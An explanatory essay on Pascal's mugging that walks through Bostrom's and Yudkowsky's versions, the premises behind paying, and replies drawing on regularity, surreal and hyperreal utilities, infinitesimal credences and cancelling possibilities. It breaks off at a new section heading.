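# Pascal's mugging: whether it is rational to refuse a threat or offer of enormous stakes

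## The mugger's offer and the case for paying

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know the outcomes of its choices. A stranger asks the agent for a small payment and, without proof, promises a vast reward for paying or threatens a vast harm for refusing. The stranger's claim is almost certainly false. Yet an agent that weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability seems bound to pay, because the stranger can always name a stake large enough to make up for the agent's disbelief. Most people think the agent should refuse, but it is difficult to say why.

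Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post about a threat. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast it as a dialogue in which a stranger makes an offer to his victim, Blaise Pascal. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument for belief in God from an infinite reward, but the stakes in the mugging are finite. The stranger is called "the mugger" in both versions, although he makes no threat in Bostrom's.

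Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a trade. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring twice its contents to his house tomorrow. Pascal declines, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his promise. Pascal says 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that he finds a promise less credible the larger it is. His wallet holds 10 livres. He might allow 1 chance in 1,000 of seeing 100 livres tomorrow, but he puts the chance of seeing 20,000 much lower because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

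So the mugger offers happiness instead of money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to deliver any finite quantity of happiness, and asks Pascal for two credences (degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1). Pascal gives a credence of one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵, that the man has such powers, and one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, that he has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight.

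The rest is arithmetic. For Pascal two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. Call that 1 util. A promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would be an even trade, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, which is roughly 200,000 times the present age of the universe:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils.

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet, though he puts his chance of getting anything in return at one in 10 quadrillion.

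A lower credence would have protected Pascal from this offer, but not from a larger one. In a sequel to the dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) describes a gang of muggers who ask each victim for his credence before deciding what to promise. Had Pascal said 10⁻²⁰, the promise of 10¹⁸ days would have been worth a hundredth of a util and he would have kept his wallet. The mugger would then have promised 10²² days, making the expected return 100 utils again. Pascal pays whenever *p* × *u* is greater than 1, where *p* is his credence and *u* is the number of days, which the mugger chooses.

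### The threat version

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too large to write out, and the problem depends on how fast these numbers grow. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, making 3↑↑↑↑3 equal to 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), which is too large for any comparison to be useful.

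A tower of three threes gives the 7.6 trillion above. Adding a fourth layer gives 3 to the power 7.6 trillion, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. By comparison, Yudkowsky puts the number of atoms in the known universe at 10⁸⁰, which has 81 digits. For the smallest probability that anyone is likely to write down, he suggests a decimal point, followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1. The Bible has a few million letters, so multiplying the four-layer number by this probability removes only a few million of its 3.6 trillion digits. The tower for 3↑↑↑3 has 7.6 trillion layers.

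A mugger can therefore name, in a few words, a stake large enough to outweigh any ordinary small probability. Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is far more complicated than it sounds, since our world would have to be a simulation run from somewhere with almost unlimited computing power, and the mugger would have to be in touch with an operator outside it. Each of these additions makes the story less probable, but on the measures of complexity Yudkowsky considers, the stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He was thinking of an artificial intelligence that would multiply the stake by its probability and act on the result, whereas a person would dismiss the mugger. Yudkowsky himself would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he left the problem open.

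### The argument in steps

Bostrom's Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, which comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If carrying the umbrella is instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the size of the differences in utility as well as the order of the outcomes. The mugger exploits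 this by offering a prize with so much utility that paying maximises expected utility, however small a probability Pascal gives to receiving it.

This requires utility to be unbounded, meaning that for any outcome and any finite amount, some other outcome is better (or worse) by that amount. No outcome has to be infinitely valuable, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity and hopes this gives him a reason to refuse, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) also continues the dialogue, and its mugger explains that he can deliver any finite amount, however large.

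The remaining premise is regularity, which requires a credence above zero for every genuine possibility, however outlandish. Hiller and Hasan's mugger appeals to it openly when Pascal tries to give a probability "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger replies that what he proposes is possible, so it should have a real, non-zero probability.

With these pieces the argument for paying looks like this.

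1. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver, if paid, is above zero.
2. Utility is unbounded, so the mugger can promise an outcome worth any number of utils.
3. As the promise grows, Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep it does not fall fast enough to cancel the growth. Some promise, multiplied by the credence that belongs to it, is worth more than any price the mugger asks.
4. Refusing does not bring a comparable chance of a comparable prize, so paying really does raise the probability of the prize by about as much as Pascal's credence suggests.
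5. Pascal ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and every outcome counts in the sum at its full probability, however small.
6. He ought to judge this payment by itself, and not as one application of a policy that muggers could learn about and exploit.

So there is some promise for which Pascal ought to hand over his wallet.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who would refuse every such promise must reject at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the standard theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining the two. Premise 2 concerns the utilities, premises 1, 3 and 4 concern the probabilities, and premises 5 and 6 concern how Pascal should act on them.

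Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to accept premise 3 without noticing. While the mugger is still offering livres, Pascal recognizes that bigger promises deserve less belief. But when the mugger asks for a single credence covering any promise he might make, Pascal answers 10⁻¹⁶. He has then lost, because the mugger only has to find a large enough promise. In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal compares this request to a game of naming the higher number, which whoever goes second can always win, and he refuses to state any odds until he hears the particular promise. His refusal is reasonable, but it does not settle the matter, because he must still have some credence in each promise once he hears it, and nothing said so far guarantees that these credences fall quickly enough as the promises grow.

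### Why not say zero?

The simplest way to avoid the conclusion is to deny premise 1. If Pascal is certain that the mugger is lying, his expected return is zero times 10¹⁸, which is zero, and a larger promise cannot raise it. The problem with this reply concerns how credences respond to evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose that the mugger, before taking any money, does something a billion times likelier if he has his powers and means to keep his word than if he does not, even after allowing for conjuring tricks. Pascal's credence rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. A second, independent feat of the same strength brings the odds to about 100 to 1 in the mugger's favour. If Pascal had started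 with a credence of zero, no number of such feats would have raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the general point that surprising evidence raises the credence in a hypothesis that predicted it, unless that credence was zero to begin with.

In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang collects three reasons that philosophers have given for regularity. The most persuasive is that breaching it is like "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what", as David Lewis put it in a remark Tang quotes. The second is that credence ought to match the strength of the evidence, and evidence against a merely improbable claim is never beyond all challenge. The third is that an agent who is certain of something that could be false will accept a bet on it that she might lose and cannot win. How bad that is remains open to argument, because she may well never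 lose the bet, whereas in the classic case the loss is sure.

Pruss (2021) argues that a credence can be too low even if it isn't zero. When we say that a theory such as relativity should be open to confirmation, we don't just mean that it could be confirmed given infinite time. If Pascal started with a probability that had enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a Bible, he would need to see hundreds of thousands of feats like the two above before he took the mugger seriously, which is more than he could see in his lifetime.

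Regularity has counterexamples. Suppose an agent knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and spreads her credence evenly over every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1. Her credence that the chance lies in some interval equals the interval's length, so her credence that it is exactly one half is zero, even though the coin could be fair. This is a serious problem for regularity as a universal principle, and some philosophers respond by allowing infinitely small credences. But the example gives Pascal little support for assigning zero credence to the mugger's claim. The zero in the coin case comes from dividing a credence of 1 among a continuum of equally credible possibilities, and nothing similar forces a credence of zero that the mugger will do as he says.

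Pascal might do better to ask which possibilities regularity requires him to give some credence. Tang distinguishes several versions. The strictest covers every claim that logic does not rule out, while more lenient ones cover only possibilities compatible with what the agent knows, or with what the agent believes. The lenient versions would let Pascal be certain that the mugger is lying, without violating regularity, if he believes it outright. But they would also let people be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE simply because they believe it, and Tang objects that this abandons the open-mindedness that made regularity attractive.

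Some writers accept the charge of dogmatism. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It defends certainty only about claims of infinite influence. For finite stakes, it proposes a credence that shrinks in proportion to the size of the effect, which denies premise 3 but not premise 1.

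### The rule for threats

In the offer version, Pascal presumably gets the prize only if he pays. In the threat version, the mugger might kill his simulated people even if Pascal pays, or spare them even if Pascal refuses, so the case for paying depends on how much payment changes the probability that they die.

If Pascal refuses, he expects to lose the harm times its probability given refusal. If he pays, he loses the price for certain, and on top of that the harm times its probability given payment. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. He should pay if

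[P(harm if I refuse) − P(harm if I pay)] × harm > price.

Suppose the harm is 10¹⁸ utils and the price is 1 util. If Pascal thinks the probability of the harm is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ if he refuses and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ if he pays, the difference is 10⁻¹⁶, so the left side is 100 and the rule favours paying. If the two probabilities are equal, the left side is zero, however many people the mugger threatens. If they are swapped, so that the mugger is slightly more likely to do the harm if Pascal pays, paying causes 100 utils of expected harm, in addition to the price.

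The choice then depends on the sign and size of the difference between two tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote that unless the probabilities cancelled exactly, any difference left over would decide the matter, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is ample. His readers disagreed about which way the difference runs. One asked why withholding five dollars should make the deaths more likely and not less. Another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. A third doubted that this holds for someone who opens a conversation with an outrageous claim from which he stands to profit. All three may be partly right, since people's general habit of honesty could survive in this man as a very faint tendency, which would be enough for the argument to work.

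### Five tests for a refusal

Pascal can easily find a rule that lets him refuse to pay, such as "Never give money to strangers." But to justify the refusal, a rule has to meet further conditions, five of which follow from the cases above.

1. The credence stays above zero. Pascal may think the mugger's claim fantastically improbable, but he does not treat it as impossible.

2. Strong evidence can still change the answer. After two feats that bring the odds to 100 to 1 in the mugger's favour, a Pascal who goes on refusing 10¹⁸ happy days for the price of one is making a mistake. Pruss's point about relativity belongs here too: the evidence required has to be of a kind that someone could actually obtain.

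3. Ordinary small risks still count. Someone with 20,000 happy days ahead of her, at 1 util each, loses 0.02 utils in expectation from a one-in-a-million chance of dying today. That is worth nearly half an hour of a happy day, and a precaution that takes her five minutes is sensible. A rule that tells her to ignore the danger because it is improbable has thrown out too much.

4. Raising the stake gives the mugger no advantage. If Pascal would refuse 10¹⁸ days and accept 10²², Russell's gang will simply open with 10²². The rule has to hold against a mugger who knows it and picks his number accordingly.

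5. The rule has a reason besides avoiding this case. Hiller and Hasan's mugger is at his most effective on this point. Their Pascal offers a credence that falls as the promise grows, and when the mugger finds a way round it, he substitutes one that falls faster. The mugger asks what recommends the new function over the old, and Pascal admits that he has no clear idea of what it should look like, apart from wanting to keep his wallet. Yudkowsky had the same worry about a remedy he considered himself, which was to count a hypothesis as less probable the more computation it would take to run. He called it "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" If costly computations really were improbable, he pointed out, one should also suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less space to compute.

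## Infinite stakes and possibilities that cancel out

Suppose the mugger threatens Pascal with an infinite harm, such as endless torment, instead of a very large finite one. Pascal's credence that the torment will follow if he refuses is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any positive number times infinity is infinity, so refusing has an expected utility of minus infinity. The same would be true if his credence were a trillion times smaller, so the mugger no longer has to ask Pascal for his credence before naming a stake.

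But Pascal also gives some credence, say 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, to the torment coming even if he pays, since the mugger may be cruel as well as powerful. The expected utility of paying is then

2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × (−∞) − 1 = −∞.

Neither act does better than the other, and the rule for threats can't break the tie. That rule comes from subtracting the expected loss of paying from the expected loss of refusing, which here is ∞ − ∞ and has no defined value. Multiplying the gap between the two credences by the stakes gives 10⁻¹⁶ × ∞, which is infinite, but this isn't a reason to pay because the rule doesn't apply when the subtraction is undefined.

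The tie gives Pascal no reason to refuse, either. Because −∞ − 1 is still −∞, giving away his wallet, or even his house, is by this calculation no worse than keeping it. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) illustrates the problem with three coin tosses, each of which gives an infinite reward on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000 utils and the third takes away 10,000 utils. The second toss is plainly the best, since it is never worse than the others and sometimes better. Yet all three have an expected utility of ∞, so the theory ranks them equally. If tails brings an infinite harm instead, the theory gives no verdict, even for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

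### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

The historical Pascal ran into infinite utility in an argument for belief in God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a single section of his *Pensées* apparently contains four such arguments, and only the third usually goes by the name of the wager. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give its modern form. Either God exists or he does not, and a person can wager for God, by believing or by living as a believer, or decline to. If God exists and she has wagered for him, her reward is infinite. The other three outcomes have finite utilities. If her credence in God is *p*, and *f* is the utility of having wagered for a God who does not exist, then wagering is worth

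(*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*) = ∞,

while not wagering is worth some finite amount. Reason therefore requires her to wager, provided that *p* is above zero.

Alan Hájek objects that the conclusion of Pascal's wager does not follow even if all its premises are true. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager only if she wins a lottery with a million tickets. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies because they leave the choice between two acts to chance. Bartha, in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), traces the observation back through Antony Duff in 1986 to Richard Jeffrey in 1983. Hájek extends it to everything the agent could do. Whatever she does today, even if she goes out for a beer, there is some chance that she will end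 up wagering for God, so all her options may already have infinite expected utility. According to Chen and Rubio, an agent who obeys regularity would therefore have to be indifferent among all her practical options.

The same objection applies to a mugger who offers Pascal an infinite reward. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay has the same infinite expected value as paying, and so does walking home, since there is some chance that Pascal will change his mind and come back. An obvious reply is that everyone would choose a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward over a 0.1 chance of the same reward. Hájek and Jackson report a similar proposal by George Schlesinger, which adds the premise that the agent should maximise the probability of wagering for God. This would answer the coin-toss objection to the wager, but it raises awkward questions about what exactly the agent's options are. Under a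 similar rule for the mugging, Pascal should pay, because his chance of torment is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ if he pays and 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ if he does not.

Pascal could object that expected utility theory was never meant for infinite stakes. Its classical versions include an axiom called continuity. If Pascal prefers salvation to a livre and a livre to nothing, there must be some gamble between salvation and nothing that he values at exactly a livre. If salvation is worth infinitely more than a livre, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation, however small, is worth more than the livre, and a zero chance is worth less. So an agent who satisfies continuity cannot have infinite utilities, and the mugger's infinite threat is outside the theory. But Hájek and Jackson also point out that continuity is compatible with unbounded utility, so the mugger can still promise 10¹⁸ happy days, or 10²².

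### Many gods

An older objection to the wager, which Chen and Rubio date to Denis Diderot in 1746, is that Pascal considered only one god, when other gods might reward other believers. Yudkowsky adds a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into Heaven. A defender of the wager can reply that most of the gods people actually believe in favour believers of some kind, so believing in one of them is still better than believing in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two answers. First, a rival infinite reward could come from a machine that gave everyone supreme pleasure, whatever they believed, rather than from a god. Second, one of the gods might punish those who wager for him and reward those who do not.

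If every option carries some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite harm, every option has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Yudkowsky thought this was enough to refute Pascal's original wager. He called infinities "featureless and blank" and "all the same size", which makes it easy to say that they cancel out. Pascal could answer a mugger's infinite threat the same way, because someone else with infinite powers might torment only those who give in to muggers.

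These replies to the infinite mugger all depend on the fact that halving ∞ or adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged, which is not true of some other kinds of infinite number.

### Infinite numbers that can be compared

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway described in the 1970s. These include all the real numbers, along with infinite numbers such as ω, which is larger than every whole number, and infinitesimal ones such as 1/ω. Surreal arithmetic follows the familiar rules, so half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is zero. Using these numbers ranks the three coin tosses correctly, because they are worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000. The coin toss also fails as an objection to the wager, since a 0.5 chance of salvation is worth only half as much as salvation.

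Now let the mugger threaten a harm of ω utils. With the credences above, refusing is worth −3 × 10⁻¹⁶ω and paying is worth −2 × 10⁻¹⁶ω − 1. Paying is better by

10⁻¹⁶ω − 1 utils,

which is infinite. The rule for threats works again, and it tells Pascal to pay. It would also tell him to pay if the mugger asked for everything he owned, because no finite price is as large as 10⁻¹⁶ω. Only if the two credences are equal do the infinite parts cancel, and then paying is worse by exactly the price.

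Chen and Rubio give a more sympathetic example of someone whom no finite sum can persuade. Theresa thinks it 0.6 likely that Odin is the true god and 0.4 likely that Ra is, and each offers an afterlife worth ω. She wagers for Odin, and no amount of money from the cult of Ra could change her mind, because switching would lower her expected utility by 0.2ω. Chen and Rubio count it as an advantage that their theory can describe someone like Theresa, since a theory restricted to finite utilities cannot. But Pascal is in the same position, except that his credences are much smaller and the mugger chose the stakes.

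Surreal utilities also change the many-gods objection. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. Every reward is worth ω and every damnation −ω, and if there is no god each way of life is worth 100. Suppose an agent's credences are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. Following Zeus is worth

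0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10,

and atheism is worth −0.5ω + 0.3ω + 0.1ω + 10, or −0.1ω + 10, so she should follow Zeus. If her credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism wins by 0.3ω + 50 to 0.1ω + 50. Rival gods cancel only if the agent's credences happen to balance. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager makes mathematical sense but cannot replace evidence about which god, if any, exists.

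If another source of infinite reward balances the mugger's offer, he can also promise a larger infinity. Some surreal infinities are larger than every finite multiple of others. When Chen and Rubio let Apollo offer atheists a reward of a higher order than anything at stake with Zeus, the 0.1 credence in Apollo outweighs the 0.5 credence in Zeus. A credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in Apollo would also outweigh it.

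Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, reaches a similar ranking with the hyperreal numbers, a different system that represents each number by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. An eternal life at 1 util a day is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, whose running totals (1, 2, 3 and so on) represent an infinite number that Ord also calls ω. An eternity at 2 utils a day is worth 2ω, and an eternity at 1 util a day that starts with one blank day is worth ω − 1. A chance *p* of an eternity is worth *p* times as much as a guaranteed one. Ord uses this to answer Hájek, since a one-in-a-million chance of making the wager is worth only a millionth as much as making it. The method has gaps, and some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are set up, but the comparisons here do not.

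Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, because it ranks even a tiny chance of an infinite good above every finite good, as long as the chance is an ordinary number above zero. He doubts that treating infinity differently would fix this, since Bostrom's mugging raises much the same problem with finite stakes. His best guess is that morality can demand only so much, so refusing might be permissible even if paying is the better act. That might help someone who has little left because muggers have asked for so much, but it helps Pascal less in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal is offered happy days for himself, and permission to make the worse choice doesn't tell him whether paying is prudent, which is what he wants to know.

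### Infinitesimal credences

If infinite utilities are allowed, Pascal may also want infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If his credence in the mugger's promise is the infinitesimal 1/ω, then a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 10¹⁸/ω utils to him, which is still infinitesimal. The same is true of 10²² days or 3↑↑↑↑3 days. No finite promise is therefore worth his wallet, even though his credence in it is above zero.

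If the credence is infinitesimal, any finite reward has only infinitesimal expected value, but a large enough infinite reward can still make the offer worth accepting. At a credence of 1/ω, a reward of ω utils has an expected value of exactly 1 util, so giving up 1 util for it is an even trade. A reward of ω² utils has an expected value of ω utils. Hájek and Jackson report that Sylvia Wenmackers reached the same conclusion about Pascal's wager: an infinitesimal credence can neutralise it, but the larger the infinite reward is compared with the credence, the more easily the wager succeeds.

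Wenmackers asks whether human beings are capable of having infinitesimal credences. Chen and Rubio reply with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number, all equally likely to win. In their example, Rene would accept a free ticket for a $10 prize but would not pay any amount for one, however small. A credence of zero that the ticket will win would not explain why she prefers having it to not having it, and any ordinary positive credence would give her a price she was willing to pay. An infinitesimal credence fits both preferences. Chen and Rubio claim only that such credences are coherent, not that they best describe anyone's state of mind.

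Even if Rene's infinitesimal credence is reasonable, Pascal needs his own reason to have one. Hers comes from dividing certainty equally among infinitely many tickets. Ord sketches a theory in which a coin tossed forever has an infinitesimal chance of never landing tails, because infinitely many tosses each halve the chance. Pascal's reasons for doubting one man's unlikely story are strong but finite.

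A more serious difficulty is that only infinitely strong evidence could raise Pascal's infinitesimal credence to an ordinary number. The billion-to-one feat from the previous section multiplies his odds by 10⁹, but a billion times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. Even after two million such feats, he would refuse every finite promise. An infinitesimal credence is above zero, as regularity requires, but it leaves Pascal as dogmatic in the face of finite evidence as a credence of zero would.

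In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives a range for the probability, from infinitesimally above zero to 10⁻¹⁶. The offer of 10¹⁸ days is then worth anything from about −1 to 99 utils, and expected utility theory has no rule for acting on such a range. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails for someone whose range of credences for God includes zero. A defender of regularity will reply that the range must exclude zero. But if its lower end is infinitesimal, the disputes about infinitesimals arise again.

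### The many muggers

The mugger doesn't need to offer an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson explain how to rebuild Pascal's wager with a finite one. Only finitely many people will ever consider the argument, so there is a smallest nonzero credence in God among them. If it is 10⁻³⁰, a reward of 10³² utils outweighs a stake of 1 util for everyone who gives God some credence. Bostrom's mugger likewise offers a finite reward, but it only has to be large enough for the credence of the one person he is trying to persuade.

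Hiller and Hasan argue that something like the many-gods objection still works when the stakes are finite. In their dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal reaches for his wallet. The stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal declines the offer of 10¹⁸ happy days, and that someone else in the alley then gives him the same number because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, and Pascal replies that he thought nobody was supposed to give zero probability to things that could happen.

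Their argument relies on what they call decision-theoretic salience. A possibility is salient in this sense once the agent has taken it into account in working out what to do, even if only as one member of a long series. Before the stranger arrived, Pascal had counted the remote chance of a huge reward for paying, because the mugger had described it, but he had counted no such chance for refusing. That was a mistake, because an act's expected utility includes everything that might follow from it, whether or not anyone has mentioned it.

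Pascal's calculation changes if he also counts what he might receive by refusing. Suppose he gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to receiving 10¹⁸ days if he pays, and the same credence to receiving the same number from some other source if he refuses. Paying is worth 100 − 1 = 99 utils and refusing is worth 100, so he keeps his wallet. He rejects premise 4, that refusing brings no comparable chance of a comparable prize. He can still accept the other premises, including unbounded utility and the rule that he should maximise expected utility.

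Pascal first defends making the two credences equal by suggesting that every story that overturns the laws of nature is about as unlikely as any other, because credence cannot fall below some minimum. The mugger points out that some of these stories are combinations of others and so must be less probable. The stranger then offers a better argument, that for each remote outcome of paying, there is a remote outcome of refusing with the same probability and value. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, but it might just as well fly into Pascal's own sink if he keeps it. The stranger allows that some of these outcomes may really be more likely than others, but says that Pascal, from his perspective, has no reason to give either set of outcomes a higher total expected value.

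An example from Hájek and Jackson supports the stranger's point about salience. Anyone in a crowded stadium might secretly have the mugger's powers and intentions. If the bare possibility of a huge reward were a good reason to hand over a wallet, Pascal should offer his to one of them before anyone asked for it. Hájek and Jackson add that these people might also inflict many days of misery on someone who gave them a wallet. But they conclude only that it is hard to see how the sums would come out, which is weaker than claiming that they come out equal.

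### Is this just ignoring small chances?

The mugger accuses Pascal of rounding a small probability down to zero, which Hiller and Hasan agree is usually irrational. Their Pascal worries that driving his car has a very slight chance of making the climate worse. Driving might also accidentally make things better, but that is less likely, so he takes the difference into account and avoids frivolous drives. On this view, however improbable an outcome is, he may ignore it only when an equal and opposite possibility cancels it.

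The mugger next argues that Pascal should reasonably fear being knocked out and robbed of his wallet. But the blow could land in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these possibilities is extremely improbable. If Pascal ignored them one by one, he would ignore the whole danger. The stranger answers that Pascal should count them all, because stepping back makes each one less likely without creating an equal risk of being knocked out some other way, and Pascal quickly takes several steps back.

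This answer handles ordinary risks well. The person with 20,000 happy days ahead of her can still take five minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, because avoiding it does not expose her to an equal danger. Hiller and Hasan's argument is also based on a general requirement that decisions count the consequences of every option, so it is not just a rule invented to avoid paying the mugger.

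### How exact must the cancellation be?

Yudkowsky did not think that the reply to Pascal's wager, that opposing possibilities cancel out, would work against finite stakes, because any difference between the two probabilities would decide the matter. An artificial intelligence that calculated the probabilities without trying to make them equal would have no reason to find that they were.

Suppose Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to receiving the promised days if he pays, and 0.999999 × 10⁻¹⁶ to receiving the same number if he refuses. These credences differ by 1 part in 10⁶, a gap of 10⁻²². The table shows what happens as the mugger raises his promise, with all values in utils.

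| Days promised | Expected reward if Pascal pays | Expected reward if he refuses | Net gain from paying, after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 99.9999 | −0.9999 |
| 10²⁰ | 10,000 | 9,999.99 | −0.99 |
| 10²² | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 100,000,000 | 99,999,900 | 99 |

At Bostrom's original 10¹⁸ days, near-cancellation is enough to justify refusing, because the leftover advantage of paying is worth only a ten-thousandth of a util. At 10²² days paying becomes an even trade, and at 10²⁴ it is worth 99 utils, as much as the original offer was before the stranger arrived. If the credences agreed to 1 part in 10¹², the mugger would have to promise 10³⁰ days to make paying worth that much. Closer agreement only means he has to promise more, as long as the credences do not fall when the promise grows. To stop him at every stake, the agreement has to be perfect, or any mismatch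 has to favour refusing.

With surreal utilities, possibilities with infinite stakes must also cancel exactly. If the harm or reward is ω and the credences in the opposing possibilities differ by 10⁻²², the difference in expected utility is 10⁻²²ω, which is larger than any finite amount. Yudkowsky's contrast between the infinite wager and the finite mugging therefore depends on treating all infinities as the same size. If Pascal can compare infinite utilities, inexact cancellation fails in both cases.

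The stranger's best defence of perfect agreement is that Pascal has no reason to favour either side. That can be a good argument for equal credences when his evidence is symmetrical. If nobody had spoken to him, he might merely wonder whether handing his wallet to a passer-by would bring him 10¹⁸ happy days. He could just as easily imagine a reward for keeping it, and he would have no reason to think one more likely than the other. But the mugger has spoken, so Pascal's evidence may not be symmetrical. Even if he doesn't know which of the two totals is larger, it doesn't follow that they are the same.

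Pairing off possibilities has a further problem if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose that paying might bring 10¹⁶ days with probability 10⁻¹⁶, 10¹⁷ days with probability 10⁻¹⁷, and so on without end, so that each possibility is worth 1 util, and that refusing has an identical list. Pascal can match the lists in order with nothing left over. The mugger's offer then adds another possibility worth 1 util to the list for paying. Pascal can still match everything by pairing the new possibility with the first item on the other list, the old first item with the second, and so on. Because a complete matching exists with or without the offer, it doesn't prove that the offer adds nothing. Ord makes a similar point about infinite populations. The people in a universe where 99 per cent are happy can be matched one to one with the people in a universe where 99 per cent are miserable, but nobody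 should conclude that the universes are equally good. Hiller and Hasan could require each pair to match in probability and in reward separately, as the stranger does at one point. That rules out the shifted matching, but Pascal then needs an exact partner for the mugger's offer.

Evidence breaks the symmetry, and strong evidence should. After two feats, each at odds of a billion to one, Pascal has good reason to expect a reward for paying and no such reason to expect one for refusing, so he pays. But weak evidence breaks it too. Suppose the mugger asks Pascal to toss a coin and correctly calls heads. An Operator of the Seventh Dimension would be sure to get it right, and an impostor would get it right half the time, so Pascal's credence in the promise roughly doubles, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Paying for 10¹⁸ days is now worth 200 − 1 = 199 utils, against 100 for refusing, so Pascal would hand over his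 wallet because of one correct call. He could avoid this if the call made a reward for refusing equally more credible, and Hiller and Hasan's Pascal does say that if the laws of nature bend in one way, they are more likely to bend in others. But the call is evidence about this particular man, who has said that he rewards payment.

The mugger asks whether his promise makes a reward for paying more probable. Hiller and Hasan answer, using Bayes' rule, that a man with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so his asking for it is evidence that he lacks them. The stranger therefore concludes that a reward for paying is "no greater" in probability than a reward for refusing, which is enough for Pascal to refuse. If it is less probable, though, the two sides no longer cancel, and the remote possibilities determine the decision, this time in favor of refusing. If the credences in the table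 are swapped, refusing is better by 101 utils at 10²⁴ days. Pascal should then keep his wallet even if a reliable friend promised him fifty happy days for handing it over.

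## What an unverifiable claim is worth as evidence

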